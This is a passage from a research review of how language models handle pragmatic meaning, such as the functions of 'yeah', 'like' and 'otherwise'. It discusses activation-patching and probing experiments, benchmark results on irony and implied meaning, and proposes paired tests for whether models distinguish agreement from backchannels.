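The researchers then used activation patching, which replaces a vector from one run of the model with the corresponding vector from another. They took the last token's vector from the version that spelled out the constraint and inserted it into the version that left the constraint unstated. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to the tempting one by 6.4, which multiplies the odds by about 590. Where the constraint didn't apply, the shift was only 0.8, whereas a patch that carried over only the answer should have pushed the model strongly towards the wrong answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the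 same patch had almost no effect (−0.07).

The correlations would have suggested the opposite, since the probe's signal correlated more strongly with the answer in GPT-OSS-20B. A correlation between a probe's output and a model's behaviour is therefore a poor substitute for an intervention.

The claim that GPT-OSS-20B encodes the constraint without using it needs some qualification. The researchers patched only one layer, and they acknowledge that patching several at once might have worked. The probe may also have relied partly on wording, because the versions with and without the constraint contain different words. It was already at least 85% accurate at layer 4, and in Kwon's study, high accuracy in early layers was a sign that the probe was relying on surface wording. Testing a bag-of-words classifier on new scenarios would help settle whether that happened here.

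Li and colleagues also tested the behaviour of 14 models, and the results show how an ordinary accuracy score can mislead. Llama-4 gave the right answer 79% of the time when the constraint applied but only 51% of the time when it didn't, because it often chose the cautious answer regardless. Seven of the models had this tendency. Asking models to reason step by step or list the preconditions first made the tendency much worse and hardly improved their answers where the constraint applied. A test of "yeah" that contains only agreements has the same problem, because a model that takes every "yeah" as consent would get full marks.

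### How well current models handle pragmatics

The best current models can label the functions of some discourse markers almost as well as experts. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 115 uses of "like" from informal British conversations. The models had to distinguish, for example, "like" before a quotation ("the guy was like no no no") from "like" in the middle of a clause ("my friends have got like nose rings"). The best models scored around 95%, while expert annotators scored 98%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored slightly below the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash.

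Most of the errors came from misjudging where a clause began or ended in transcripts with irregular punctuation and overlapping speech. The instructions defined the categories largely by whether "like" could be left out and how it connected to the words around it. This task relies more on syntax than deciding whether "yeah" is agreement or a backchannel, so the 95% figure may be too optimistic for "yeah".

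Scores can also depend heavily on the prompt. In *BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025), GPT-5-mini had to identify the function of "otherwise" in 294 examples. It scored 35.5% when the prompt only named the possible functions, 43.9% with a definition of each and 71.8% with an example as well. With the added information, the score of the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B fell from 23.9% to 16.2%. For "just" in film subtitles, GPT-5-mini's best score was 63.4%. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, so these figures probably understate what the strongest models can do now.

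In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested eight models on a wider range of pragmatic skills in English and Mandarin Chinese, including irony, indirect requests and deceit. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, averaging 93.5% in English and 92.9% in Chinese. Some questions used short scenarios written for the test, and others used dialogue from television comedies. The table gives the English scores for the three skills tested with both kinds of question. "Implied meaning" covers cases where a speaker hints at something by breaking a conversational rule, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer.

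| Skill | Gemini 3.5 Flash, written scenarios | Gemini 3.5 Flash, TV dialogue | Llama-3-8B, written scenarios | Llama-3-8B, TV dialogue | Native speakers, TV dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 100% | 78.3% | 35.0% | 30.0% | 66.0% |
| Irony | 97.3% | 95.0% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 85.0% |
| Implied meaning | 98.3% | 86.7% | 43.3% | 40.0% | 79.0% |

Averaged over these skills, every model did worse on the dialogue than on the written scenarios. Gemini still outscored the ten native speakers on all three skills in English. Its lead in humour may be partly due to memory. The correct answer was the original punchline, and the model may have seen the script in training, although the researchers had replaced the characters' names. The models' wrong answers on the dialogue were more likely than people's to be the literal interpretation. For irony in Chinese, 76% of the models' errors were literal,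 compared with 15% of people's.

Llama-3-8B belongs to the same family and size class as the model with the highest silhouette scores in the English backchannel study. Qwen3-8B had less distinct clusters in that study but did better on these tests, averaging 59.0% in English against Llama-3-8B's 53.0%. Two models are far too few to establish a pattern, and none of the questions concerned backchannels. But neither this comparison nor the dialogue-act probe in the backchannel study supports the idea that tighter clusters mean better pragmatic skills.

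An older test has a design that would suit "yeah" better. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) places the same sentence in two contexts. For example, "It's nice outside" answers a question about the weather in one context and hints that a husband should get off the sofa in the other. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored 71.9%, and people scored 77.6%. GPT-4 scored 84.7% on direct uses but 58.1% on indirect ones. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

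The answer key also needs checking, because when everyone gives the same "wrong" answer, the label is probably wrong. In one question, a restaurant employee tells a queue of customers that the food has sold out. The official answer is that this is a suggestion to go elsewhere, but all 52 people and all 12 models took it as information.

The "yeah" test suggested earlier for closed models works like the Korean test. It uses pairs of conversations in which "yeah" follows an explanation in one and a proposal in the other. The researcher should give credit only when the model gets both conversations right. A model that treats every "yeah" as agreement would score 50% on single conversations but 0% on pairs.

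### When behaviour and clusters disagree

If an open model passes this test but its vectors for "yeah" form no clusters that match function, it is still competent at the task. The difference between the vectors for each function may be too small for k-means to detect, in which case a probe at the same token should find it.

As the earlier comparison with word length suggested, the model may instead work out the function at a later token, which can attend directly to the explanation or the proposal. To test this with patching, the researcher replaces the vector for "yeah" after the explanation with the one after the proposal and checks whether the model's continuation changes. If it doesn't, even when the patch covers every layer, the model isn't getting the function from that token, and the researcher should look at later ones, such as the last token before the reply, where Kwon found the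 sender's intent. A model might also pass by following a surface cue, so the pairs should include wordings that break any obvious pattern.

The opposite case, where clusters match function but the model behaves badly, is harder to interpret. The clusters may only reflect wording, position or speaker, so those explanations need to be ruled out first. If the clusters survive these controls, the model may have the information but fail to use it, as Kwon's smaller models often did by default. The easiest way to test this is with a better prompt, given how much definitions and examples helped GPT-5-mini. If a clear instruction fixes the behaviour, the model had the ability but did not apply it without being told to.

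If prompting fails, the researcher can try steering or patching. An improvement would show that the information can influence the output, provided that random directions don't produce the same improvement and other replies stay intact. If nothing works, the clusters may still be useful for sorting transcripts, but they are no evidence that the model can respond appropriately to a "yeah". A failed intervention also doesn't prove that the model never uses the information, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, direction or strength.
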